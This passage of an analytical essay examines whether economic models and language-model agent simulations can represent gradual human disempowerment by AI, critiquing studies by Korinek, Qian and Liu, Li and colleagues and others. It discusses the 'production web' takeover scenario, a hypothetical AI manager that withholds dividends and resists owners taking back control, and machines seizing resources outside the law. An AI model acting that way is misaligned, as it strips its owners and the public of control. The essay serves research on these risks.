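| Prominence of alarming news | Set outside the model |
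| Rebuilding of capacity | Absent from the equation |

The two numbers with a published basis are also weakly supported. None of the studies measured a government that had handed its decisions to advanced AI. Sahoo bases a 10 to 20% monthly loss of cognitive skill on an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The title suggests the opposite conclusion, and verbal short-term memory is a very different kind of skill.

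Sahoo also compared the model with the US federal budget. Spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and didn't recover when the economy did. Sahoo gives this as a fall from 86% to 52% of federal spending, which can't be right, because $150 billion was under 6% of the roughly $2.7 trillion the government spent in 2007. The budget data might show that neglect persists after a crisis, but they can't show whether delegation to AI causes it, because governments delegated few decisions to AI for most of those years.

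Sahoo's equations also leave out public resistance. A modeller could add it by tracking the strength of the laws that restrain AI companies, P, and the fraction of their effect that lobbying removes, K. The restraint that companies face is then P × (1 − K). In a made-up example, P and K both start at zero. Voters and legislators take four years to respond, after which P rises by 0.1 a year. K rises by 0.1 a year from the start, up to a limit of 0.9. By year 8, P is 0.4 and K is 0.8, so the restraint is 0.08. By year 12, P has doubled to 0.8, but K has reached 0.9, so the restraint is still 0.08. If K had risen half as fast, the restraint would have been 0.24 in year 8 and 0.32 in year 12.

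Some of the inputs to such a simulation can be measured. Past laws give an idea of how long legislation takes, and many lobbyists have to disclose what they spend. But spending is not the same as political influence. Companies could double their lobbying budgets and achieve nothing, or win a single exemption that makes a law useless. Any date the simulation gives for when it becomes too late to act therefore depends heavily on how the modeller chooses to convert money into influence.

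### How much are votes worth without work?

A small illustration can isolate the missing number. Let x be the public's political influence, from 0 to 1, and let h be its share of the country's income, including transfers. L is the labour share, and the public owns no capital. The two equations are

x = v + (1 − v)h

h = L + m·x·(1 − L)

In the first equation, v is the influence people would keep through votes and rights if they had no income. The rest of their influence depends on their share of income. In the second equation, people receive their wages plus a share of capital income that grows with their influence. If m is 0.5, people with full influence receive half of all capital income.

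Suppose automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 10% and votes alone count for nothing (v = 0). With influence at its earlier level of 0.75, transfers would keep the public's share of income at about 44%. But influence then falls to 0.44, which reduces transfers and lowers influence further, to 0.30, then 0.23, and eventually 0.18. If v is 0.5, the same fall in the labour share leaves influence at 0.71.

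| Labour share | Influence if v = 0 | Influence if v = 0.2 | Influence if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 45% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

While most people still work for a living, the three columns are fairly close together, so observers with imprecise data could find it hard to tell which one describes their country. At a labour share of 45%, about where Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario ends, influence has fallen noticeably in all three columns but has not collapsed in any. The columns differ clearly only after labour has lost most of its value, when it may be too late to act on the information.

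There are reasons to think v is above zero. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* notes that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. These transfers could in principle continue indefinitely. But pensioners live among a working majority that expects to grow old, and they often paid taxes for decades, so their pensions don't show what would happen if almost nobody worked. Epoch AI also acknowledges that people might want a firmer guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy.

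### Can people regain lost influence?

In these equations, restoring the labour share to 60% also restores influence, because each labour share corresponds to only one level of influence. The loss becomes harder to reverse if transfers depend on a minimum amount of influence. Suppose v is 0 and the government pays transfers only while x is at least 0.5. Influence then equals 2L/(1 + L) with transfers and L without them.

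| Labour share | Influence while the share is falling | Influence while it is recovering |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 34% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

As the labour share falls, transfers keep influence above 0.5 until the share reaches one third. Below that, the government stops paying and influence suddenly drops from 0.5 to about 0.33. Raising the labour share back to 40% doesn't undo this, because people without transfers have an influence of only 0.40 and can't make the government pay again. Transfers resume only when the labour share reaches one half. Two short equations and a threshold are enough to produce this hysteresis.

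Whether the collapse happens depends on v. If v is 0.2, the collapse happens when the labour share falls below one sixth, and recovery starts when it reaches 37.5%. If v is one third or more, people who already receive transfers have enough influence to keep their transfers even when the labour share is zero, so the collapse never happens.

Oil states offer some evidence on whether citizens can regain political influence. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic relative to the general trend. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 points out of 100 relative to that trend. Government revenue fell while protests and electoral competition increased,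 as rentier theory predicts. State violence didn't increase, and after about a decade it declined.

Governments can become more accountable when they lose an independent source of income, which suggests that people who lose political influence can sometimes regain it. But oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil, even after their peaks. Andersen and colleagues also observed governments that were running out of money. A state living off AI might never run out, and it could use its years of financial independence to make itself harder to challenge.

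The illustration can easily include that possibility. Suppose v is 0 and, after the collapse, the government automates its police, which halves the influence that any given income buys. Restoring the labour share to 60% would then raise influence only to 0.30. Influence would reach 0.5, the level at which transfers resume, only if labour received all of the country's income. The loss is then effectively permanent, but only because of the assumption about the police. With v at one third or more, the same government would never have stopped the transfers. A simulation can therefore easily represent irreversible disempowerment, but whether it appears depends on how much influence people keep when nobody needs their work, which no one has measured.

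## Can the models show an economy that no longer serves people?

The owners in the models above are all people or states, and so are the customers in a standard CGE model. Such a model can show people getting poorer, but it can't show an economy that grows to serve something other than people, which is the strongest version of the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that almost all economic activity might eventually go towards AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure running calculations unrelated to human goals.

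### Where demand comes from in a CGE model

Firms in a CGE model buy steel, electricity and software from each other only to make something they can sell. In a standard model, each chain of sales ends with households, governments, foreign buyers or investment. When a company invests in a data centre, the money in the model comes from savings out of income that belongs to households, governments or foreigners.

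If AI systems began ordering data centres for purposes of their own, a modeller would have no suitable category for the orders. Counting them as a firm's ordinary purchases would require someone to buy what the firm makes, and counting them as investment would require someone to save for it. Modellers also usually judge a change by how much better off it makes households, which leaves out such a buyer. GDP can grow faster than consumption, as it does in Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia, but the extra machines in that model still make things for people.

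This limit is a convention. The equations represent a household as an income and a rule for spending it, so a modeller could add an AI buyer with its own income and spending rule, and the computer would solve for prices as before. The new numbers would be hard to support with evidence, because nobody has data on what AI systems would buy for themselves. The modeller would also have to explain how the AI systems came to have money.

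### Machines that make machines

The mathematician von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, described an economy with no final customers at all. He first presented it at Princeton in 1932. Goods in his model come from other goods through a list of possible processes. Running process i once uses up a_ij units of good j and produces b_ij units of it. If the economy runs each process x_i times and grows by a factor of G every year, then for every good

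G × Σ_i a_ij x_i ≤ Σ_i b_ij x_i

This means that each year's output has to cover the next year's inputs. A second condition concerns prices, y_j, and the interest factor, R. For every process,

R × Σ_j a_ij y_j ≥ Σ_j b_ij y_j

so no process earns more than the going rate of interest. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that G equals R. Technology alone determines both, and nobody's preferences appear anywhere. Workers' food is a cost of production, like fuel, and all income beyond their necessities goes back into production.

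Suppose an automated economy starts the year with 100 robots and 100 units of energy. Robot factories use 60 robots and 40 units of energy, and end the year with 120 robots. Power stations use the other 40 robots and 60 units of energy to produce 120 units of energy. Both stocks have grown by 20%, and if a robot and a unit of energy have the same price, both industries earn a 20% return. If they reinvest everything, the economy is about six times as large after ten years, even though no person has bought anything from it.

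This kind of model can also include human consumption. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains how Michio Morishima added spending by workers and owners in 1960. The robot economy can keep producing without any human consumption, growing by 20% a year. If its owners consume half of each year's profit, growth falls to 10%.

Von Neumann's model therefore shows that an economy could run without human customers, but it doesn't explain why one would, because he assumed that all surplus income gets reinvested. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell suggested a reason in *TASRA* (2023), a survey of ways that AI could harm whole societies. In their fictional story of a "production web", companies adopt software that helps managers, and the managers gradually let it do their jobs. Fully automated companies work and negotiate faster than others, so they prefer to trade with each other.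 Companies that insist on keeping people fall behind. Eventually, automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can get everything they need from each other.

Life improves for most people at first. Goods get cheaper, and many workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. But the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human executives. As the companies come to need people less, they do less that benefits people, and they begin to use up farmland and drinking water. People notice too late, partly because they now depend on the same companies for basic goods.

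The story is a chain of plausible steps with no estimate of how likely any of them is. An ABM could test some of them. A modeller could let firms choose suppliers by both price and speed, make every human approval add a day to a deal, and see whether the automated firms end up trading mainly with each other. That alone would not be alarming, since many existing companies sell only to other companies. The dangerous step is the later one, where the firms would keep growing even if people stopped buying. The modeller could test for it by cutting household spending halfway through a run and checking whether the automated firms shrink, as ordinary suppliers would, or carry on as a closed loop.

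### How people can get poorer while output grows

Von Neumann assumed that natural resources were unlimited, so the machines in his economy never take anything that people need. Anton Korinek, who had asked with Joseph Stiglitz whether machines could price people out of necessities, built a model with a fixed resource. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both supply work, and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. In his simplest version, output is

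Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities.

Suppose 100 people work on 100 acres, α is 0.5, and a machine does as much work as a person. Without machines, output is 100. Workers and landowners each receive half, so one person's wage pays the rent on one acre.

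Then 300 machines arrive. Four times as many workers now share the same land, so output only doubles. An extra worker adds half as much as before, so the wage falls by half. Land is now scarcer relative to labour, so the rent on each acre doubles. A person's wage now pays the rent on only a quarter of an acre.

The number of machines depends on their upkeep, because adding a machine is worthwhile as long as it earns at least what it costs to run. If upkeep is 0.25 units of output a year, the number stops growing at 300. If cheaper hardware reduces upkeep to 0.05, it stops at 9,900.

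| | No machines | 300 machines | 9,900 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wages of the 100 people | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Earnings of the machines | 0 | 75 | 495 |
| Rent on the land | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Land that one person's wage can rent | 1 acre | 0.25 acres | 0.01 acres |

In the last column, output is ten times as high, but a wage buys 90% less of what the economy makes and 99% less land. People who live on wages therefore have serious trouble affording food and housing, which both require land.

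But if the same 100 people own all the land, they receive 505 in the last column, compared with 100 at the start. Whether they also own the machines makes no difference, because upkeep takes everything the machines earn. Korinek points out that one could equally describe these machines as the property of people or as "emancipated but broke". Ownership of the machines is irrelevant only when competition leaves no AI rent of the kind in Wossnig's model. If AI systems, or companies they control, owned the land instead, they could spend the 500 on more machines, which would push wages down further.

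Korinek then lets machine productivity grow indefinitely. Human wages and the human population shrink towards zero unless people keep the rights to all the scarce resources, AI has no use for the scarce resources that people need, or AI depends on something that only human workers can provide. The second condition might hold if, for example, data centres ran on desert sunlight and took no farmland or water.

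The result for wages is more convincing than the one for population. Korinek took the link between resources and population from Thomas Malthus, but people in rich countries have generally had fewer children as their incomes rose. People who became poor would not necessarily die out, especially if someone supported them. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, another presentation from 2018, Korinek suggests paying everyone enough to live on, or reserving some resources for people through restricted property rights. Restricting sales of those resources might be necessary because AI systems that were more productive or more patient than people could keep outbidding them. He also suggests steering technology in a different direction.

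### AI agents as independent producers

*Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025) lets AI agents produce goods separately from people, which most models do not. It compares five versions of an economy based on Chinese data, with fixed population and capital.

| Version | What AI agents do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Output stays constant |
| 2 | Help people, using 15% of the capital | Output is 23.4% higher than in version 1 by year 20 |
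| 3 | Help people, and gain from connections with each other | Output is 0.15% higher than in version 2 in year 1 and 0.40% higher in year 20 |
| 4 | Produce on their own | Output is higher than in version 2 from the start and grows faster |
| 5 | Produce on their own, and gain from connections with each other | Output pulls further ahead of version 4 every year |

In version 2, output was highest when people used 76% of the capital and AI agents used 24%. Qian and Liu concluded that AI would contribute most to growth as an independent producer, and that connections between agents would speed up growth.

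We can learn little about AI from these numbers, however. In version 2, Qian and Liu's formula puts output 21.5% above the people-only economy even when the index of AI capability is zero. Two decades of improvement in AI capability account for less than two percentage points of the gain. The benefit of connections is also tiny, although Qian and Liu describe it as a key accelerator.

The advantage of independent AI comes mostly from how the paper sets AI's efficiency. It first estimates how productive Chinese workers were in 2010. It then calculates what people would have produced in 2019 at the same efficiency and credits AI agents with the rest of that year's GDP. This attributes about 40% of China's 2019 output to AI agents, three years before ChatGPT, and makes AI's efficiency figure more than five times the figure for people. Almost any real source of growth in the 2010s, such as better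 management or better factories, therefore counts as the work of AI.

Despite its name, the model also has little in common with the ABMs described earlier. All people are identical, all AI agents are identical, and a single formula gives total output. The model has no prices, wages, households or owners. When Qian and Liu give AI agents more capital, output rises, but people have less capital. By their formula, giving AI agents half of the capital would cut what people produce by about a quarter compared with version 1. The model doesn't determine who would receive the AI agents' output, so "independent" describes only how they produce it.

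### Producing, owning and deciding

A modeller can separately give an AI the capacity to produce, ownership of the income it earns, and authority over decisions. An AI that drives a taxi has the capacity to produce. If it kept the fares, it would also own its income. If it chose which taxis to buy and which cities to serve, it would have authority, even if every fare went to a human owner.

Qian and Liu gave AI agents only productive capacity, as do most of the automation models in earlier sections. Korinek's machines can also have income of their own, but he didn't model machines managing someone else's income. In the production web, AI has both the productive capacity and the authority. The companies still have human boards, but the boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

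Authority is the hardest of the three to see in data. Most CGE modellers start from national accounts, which countries compile according to shared rules. The latest version of these rules is the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). A draft chapter from the UN Statistics Division defines an economic actor as an entity that can own assets, take on debts and do business in its own right. The previous rules did not mention AI, according to a guidance note from the same division. Strassner's presentation for the International Monetary Fund, *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, describes a new line for AI within computer software. This will make companies' investment in AI easier to see, but it treats AI as something that economic actors own.

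Suppose a woman owns a haulage company and pays a manager $100,000 a year to choose its routes, lorries and suppliers. She replaces him with an AI service that costs $20,000. Statisticians will record $100,000 less in wages, $20,000 more in purchased services and $80,000 more in profit. They would record the same changes if she had replaced a mechanic with a diagnostic service at the same prices, so the accounts don't show that an AI now runs the company. They also won't change if she later stops reading the AI's reports and approves everything it proposes.

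The difference can become large when the AI also decides what to do with profits. Suppose a company starts with a profit of 100, earns 20% a year on its capital, and reinvests whatever it doesn't pay out. Its human owners want 60% of the profit, but an AI manager pays out only 10%.

| | Owners decide | AI manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 8% | 18% |
| Dividends at the start | 60 | 10 |
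| Dividends after 20 years | 280 | 274 |
| Total profit after 20 years | 466 | 2,739 |

After 20 years, the owners receive about the same dividends either way. But under the AI manager, the company is almost six times as large, and 90% of its profit goes to projects that the manager chose. On paper the owners are much richer, because they own all the new assets. An economist looking at the accounts might conclude that the owners had chosen to save for the long term.

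Reinvestment may still serve the owners if they can eventually get the money back. To test this, the modeller needs to have the simulated owners ask for it. If they demand higher dividends in year 20 and receive them, they were only postponing consumption. If the manager can refuse, or persuade them to withdraw the request, the owners have lost control even though they still own all their property.

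Korinek sees large technology companies as early examples of this kind of separation because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves and accumulate wealth, while their shareholders have very limited control. He also lists rising pay for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley as consistent with the rise of artificial agents. But a boom in software that people wanted to buy would also raise both, and founders with special voting shares can ignore other shareholders even without AI.

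### Could firms do without people?

Some economists expect production to collapse if people can't afford to buy anything. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives an example in which machines could produce 10,000 units of fish and coconuts, but their owners want only 200. Nobody else has any money, so most of the machines stand idle. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2019) present a formal model in which, under certain conditions, workers who lose good jobs to smart machines can't buy what the machines make. Everyone is then worse off in the long run unless the government redistributes income.

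Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand. Korinek and Imas disagree because they make different assumptions about who else might buy things. In Imas's example, only people want goods, and the owners already have enough. In Korinek's model, machines use resources to maintain and multiply themselves, so they are customers too. Neither result shows whether real AI systems would want anything, and if they did, they would still need a way to pay for it.

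This leads to the legal objection that a firm with no human owners or customers would have no obvious source of claims on land, energy or anything else. People run the registries that record property and the courts that enforce contracts, and they would have little reason to protect a claim that benefited nobody. They could take the land back. On this view, machines that traded only with each other would lose their legal claims before they could crowd anyone out.

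The objection is strong against firms that openly belong to no one, at least while governments still answer to people. It is much weaker against the production web, whose companies can keep their human owners. Every deed and contract can name a company with human shareholders, and courts would enforce these claims as they do today. Korinek also notes that machines could gain resources outside the law, as computer viruses already do when they use other people's computing power.

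A government with the legal right to cancel the companies' claims might still hesitate to do it. Critch and Russell compare the production web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down. If automated companies supplied a tenth of a country's food and electricity, a government could seize their land and find other suppliers, but doing so could leave people hungry if the companies supplied nearly all of it. In Critch and Russell's story, even a successful shutdown causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

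## Do language-model agents make better simulations?

In most agent-based models, simulated people follow rules that a modeller wrote in advance. Economists can base some of those rules on past behaviour, but they have no record of how people behave when machines can do nearly all their work. Some researchers now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to make the decisions instead. Because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, it might respond plausibly to situations that nobody has a tested rule for.

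### How a simulated household decides

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example of the message that a simulated household receives each month. The message tells the language model that it is Adam Mills, who is 58, lives in San Antonio and delivers newspapers. He can expect to earn $567 if he works this month. He spent $545 last month and has $13,072 in savings. The message also lists tax rates, the interest rate and the price of goods, and mentions that wages and prices have fallen. The model must answer with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how willing he is to work and one for the share of his savings and income he wants to spend on essential goods.

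If the model outputs 0.9 and 0.04, the program gives Adam a 90% chance of working. If he works, his intended spending is 4% of about $13,640, or $546, ignoring tax. This is enough for about 4.3 units at $126.78 each.

Ordinary equations calculate the rest. In *EconAgent*, the earlier simulation that introduced this design, wages and prices respond to shortages. If households want 100 units and only 80 are in stock, the shortage is 20%, so wages rise by a random amount of up to 1% and the price by up to 2%. Every quarter, the simulation also prompts the language model to review recent months, and its output can influence later decisions. Newer simulations give agents more choices. In *EconSimulacra* (2026), the model receives an agent's memories, stress level and surroundings, and can have the agent shop, travel, sleep or post on a social network.

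A written rule is much easier to inspect than a language model. Anyone can change a number in Bordot and Lorentz's spending rule, for example, and run the program again. A language model contains no such number, so Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, had to analyse each household's 240 monthly decisions statistically to find out what influenced them. Savings had a clear effect on spending in all 100 households, while the expected wage had a clear effect on willingness to work in only 60.

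Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid writing rules. An agent tries different actions, receives a score for the results, and learns to do what scores well. In the AI Economist, a project by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, simulated workers and the government that taxed them learned at the same time. The modeller still has to choose the score, which for a worker might rise with income and fall with hours worked. A single score suits an AI system that a company has trained to maximise profit better than it suits a person, who rarely pursues one fixed goal. When Li and colleagues put reinforcement-learning agents into their own simulated economy, about 46% were unemployed.

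### From EconAgent to a town in Nepal

Li and colleagues simulated 20 years of an economy whose households were run by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%, and after the third year inflation stayed within 5% of zero. The economy also reproduced two stylised facts, broad regularities that economists expect a model to match. Wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and unemployment rose when output growth slowed. Households that followed rules from two older agent-based models produced larger swings and reversed the first regularity. But those rules came from more complex models, and Li and colleagues used them in an economy with no firms, so the comparison may be unfair to the older models.

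The lack of firms also changes the meaning of unemployment. Everyone in *EconAgent* gets a job offer every month and is unemployed only if they turn it down. No employer can replace Adam Mills with a delivery robot, so the simulation can't show automation displacing anyone, however realistic its households are.

Wang and colleagues added a second language model that sets tax rates for 50 households over ten years. They compared its taxes with the US federal income tax, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and no tax at all. The model's taxes produced the best long-run combination of equality and what the paper calls productivity, but the paper measures productivity as average wealth, and output per hour never changes in the simulation. Wang and colleagues also instructed the tax planner to build the society it considered best, so the simulation can't show a government losing interest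 in its citizens, which is the political half of gradual disempowerment.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a more detailed simulated economy, with 100 agents and 762 businesses on a map of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. Agents work shifts, shop and talk, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages. The program tracks every rupee. Most of the 91 runs covered two simulated weeks.

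When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but total wages barely changed. Wages therefore fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Labour's share fell further than in any automation scenario described so far, even though machines had replaced no workers. Owners left wages and prices largely as they were. In a typical run, agents used the price-setting tool in about 18 of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the design itself made prices sticky. They did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result.

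The agents also spent very little when given extra money. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, which still had 96.7% of the money 13 days later. The researchers compare this with people, who typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall. The true gap is probably smaller, because one of the studies behind the human figure measured spending over three months.

Replacing the language model changed the economy far more than removing the agents' memories did.

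| | Different language model | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| Median wealth | −22.9% | −4.1% |
| Wealth Gini | +5.8% | +0.4% |
| Agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking | +62.4% | −9.0% |
| Failure rate of economic actions | +110.4% | −4.4% |

All the changes in the first column were statistically significant and none in the second were, though Regmi and colleagues had only six pairs of runs for the memory test. *Shachi* (2025) reports a similar problem with *EconAgent*, whose economy developed differently depending on which language model ran the households. A modeller who picks a language model is therefore making an assumption about behaviour that they can't write down.

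The results also depended on the length of the run. After two weeks, 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, and after 12 weeks, 45% had. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, and long simulations of this kind are expensive. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each main scenario but completed nine, partly because they chose to make each run longer.

### Learning from household surveys instead

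*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates households with neural networks trained to imitate real American households in spending surveys from 2014 to 2018. These networks are not language models, so they contain no knowledge from books or news. Mi and colleagues tested them on surveys from 2020 to 2024.

The program starts from each household's previous spending and predicts only the change, which makes the 94.9% overlap between the simulated and real distributions of household spending less impressive. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting the average change for everyone scores 1, the program scored 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for working hours. It was therefore only slightly better than assuming the average change at predicting how a particular household would respond to new circumstances, which is what a simulation of AI's effects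 most needs to get right. It also predicted that 7% of people would have no working hours, while about 24% of people in the test data reported none.

The full model missed the fall in output in 2020. When Mi and colleagues imposed a cut in working hours to represent the pandemic, hours fell by 7.8%, output fell by 3.3% and the hourly wage rose by 4.5%. These changes, measured in logarithms so that they add up, leave labour's share of output unchanged. The model uses a standard production formula that fixes this share when markets are competitive, so it can't produce a falling labour share without a different formula, however well its households imitate people.

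Mi and colleagues used a language model only to choose government policy. When it could test tax proposals in the simulation first, simulated GDP in 2025 was 10.3% higher after a pandemic shock than when it chose taxes directly. Since the same simulation tested the proposals and scored the outcome, this mainly shows that the language model could find policies that scored well in that simulation. When Mi and colleagues told it to maximise welfare instead, it chose higher taxes, and GDP ended up 11% lower than when it chose taxes directly. As in *TaxAgent*, the researchers set the government's goal.

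### Do the agents behave like people?

A simulation that uses language models in place of people has to match what people do, but few studies test this well. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations of social behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective judgements, such as whether a conversation seemed believable, including 15 that relied on them entirely. Some researchers used one language model to judge another's output. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress, but they found that researchers often tested the wrong thing. Natural-sounding conversation is poor evidence that a simulated worker would retrain, move to another city or go on strike.

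Language models also tend to give answers that are too similar. According to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), they represent only a narrow range of human behaviour around the most common response. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists the same concern. This could seriously distort a simulation of political resistance. In sociologist Mark Granovetter's classic example, 100 people each join a riot once enough others have. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on, so eventually all 100 join. If everyone instead had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would start. Simulated citizens who all gave the typical answer could therefore accept disempowerment that real citizens would resist. Simulated citizens could also resist more than real ones would if they copied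 each other too much. Larooij and Törnberg cite a simulation of Reddit in which agents copied each other's reactions more than people do.

Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Li and colleagues tell simulated households when they have "become unemployed", partly to make them more willing to work the next month. Removing the personal profiles and descriptions of economic conditions from the program made unemployment unrealistically steady. If a researcher described an AI system as a "helpful assistant" in one run and a "replacement" in another, the households might respond differently although nothing in the economy had changed. A modeller can check for this by rewording the messages and repeating the simulation, but each run is expensive. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that 100 agents with ten interactions each per step need 100,000 calls to a language model for a run of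 100 steps.

### Remembering the past instead of simulating it

Economists often test a model by checking whether it reproduces events that its author did not use to build it. This is hard to do with a language model whose training data describes those events. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in various quarters. They told it to ignore everything that happened after 2010, but it was right 98.0% of the time for later quarters, compared with 97.6% for earlier ones. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. That last figure is imprecise because only a few such quarters were available, but the instruction clearly hadn't worked.

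Removing names and dates didn't reliably help either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors, with the company's name, dates, places and numbers removed. It still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that language models recall some recent statistics precisely but are less accurate about older ones. The models also mix up figures from different periods and combine first estimates with later revisions. A simulation of an early industrial economy might therefore suffer less from exact recall than one of the 2008 financial crisis, but the language model would still contain information about how industrialisation turned out.

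One test in *EconAgent* has this problem. Li and colleagues told their simulated households that the US government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, and simulated unemployment jumped. But GPT-3.5 was trained on text written up to September 2021, which covered the real jump in unemployment. The households may have worked out that a pandemic makes work riskier, or the model may have repeated its training text. Either would produce the same result, so the test can't show which happened. The stylised facts raise a similar doubt, because both appear in economics textbooks.

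Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models only on events after their training data ends, or by training a model solely on text from before the period they want to study. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend both. Neither method would provide evidence about a disempowered society. Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. The nearest descriptions of a world where human work has no value are forecasts and science fiction, so simulated citizens might reproduce those accounts instead of behaving as real people would.

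Real people may also come to behave more like language models. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people follow AI advice, their behaviour enters the data used to train later models, and those models advise more people. If most households asked an AI whether to accept a job or how much to save, simulated households run by that AI would become more accurate because real households had handed part of the decision to it.

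### When the agents stand for AI

The low spending in Regmi and colleagues' town is a defect if the agents represent Nepalese shopkeepers, but a finding about how AI systems handle money if they represent AI systems that run shops. In the second case, the language model is an example of the technology under study, so it doesn't have to imitate anyone. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) uses language models this way, in an artificial market where AI agents search, negotiate and pay on behalf of customers and businesses. Researchers can use it to measure how well the customers do and how easily someone can manipulate their agents.

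Experiments like these can reveal behaviour that nobody programmed. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of four AI agents share a resource for up to twelve rounds. Across eleven language models, giving one agent power over the others cut the groups' survival rate by 64.9% on average. AI agents that cooperate as equals may therefore stop cooperating when some have more power than others, as some probably would in a real economy. But the instructions used words such as "boss" and "king", so the agents' behaviour may partly reflect descriptions of bosses and kings in their training data.

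We also don't know how long such findings will hold. Regmi and colleagues used two models small enough to run on their own computers, and the two models produced quite different economies. Companies can train later models to spend more, bargain harder or obey their owners more closely. An experiment on today's agents therefore tests only one possible population of AI systems. To learn which behaviour is likely to last, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation and look for results that persist or change steadily as models improve.

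### Watching agents hand over decisions

Language-model simulations could be especially useful for studying delegation. In a rule-based model, the modeller has to specify when a manager hands a decision to AI. A language-model agent can weigh the arguments and choose, and another agent can try to persuade it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) comes close to this kind of simulation. Each agent either keeps control of its own affairs, at a cost, or delegates to a centre, another agent that may exploit those who join. The experiment used two language models and recorded 4,551 decisions about whether to volunteer as a centre and 1,988 about whether to exploit the members.

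All the participants in that experiment are AI agents, so it doesn't show when a person would delegate to a machine. The agents can leave a centre, and the rules prevent restrictions on rejoining from becoming permanent. These rules suit a study of how agents choose between centres, but they rule out the permanent loss of control that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns about. *Who's in Charge?* points out that deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself. A simulation that counts only how many decisions people hand over would not distinguish a woman who lets software choose her delivery routes from one who can no longer stop using it.

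A better experiment would let the owners try to take back control. For example, a researcher could give a simulated company an AI manager and, after 20 years, have the owner demand higher dividends, as in the earlier example of reinvested profits. The manager could agree, delay, or argue that the company needs the money. Unlike an equation, it could produce an argument the researcher had not thought of. But the researcher would still have to write the simulated law that determines whether the owner could overrule a manager who refused.

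Human volunteers could play the owners while language models played the managers. The managers would then be actual AI systems, and researchers would not have to assume that a language model gives up control as easily as a person does. Such an experiment could measure how often people accept a manager's excuses and whether they check its work less over time. But volunteers could regain control by leaving the experiment, so it would not reproduce a loss of control that is hard to reverse.

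## Have the models reproduced past technological transitions?

Economists have compared several equation-based models with past transitions. Unlike language models, these models contain no written accounts of the past, but the comparisons still aren't blind, because modellers know what happened and can keep adjusting a model until it fits.

*Johansen's contribution to CGE modelling* (Dixon and Rimmer) lists four ways to validate a CGE model: checking the code, comparing results with back-of-the-envelope calculations, fitting history, and forecasting. Checking the code is strictly verification rather than validation, because it shows only that the program does what its author intended. "Fitting history" can mean several things, some much more demanding than others.

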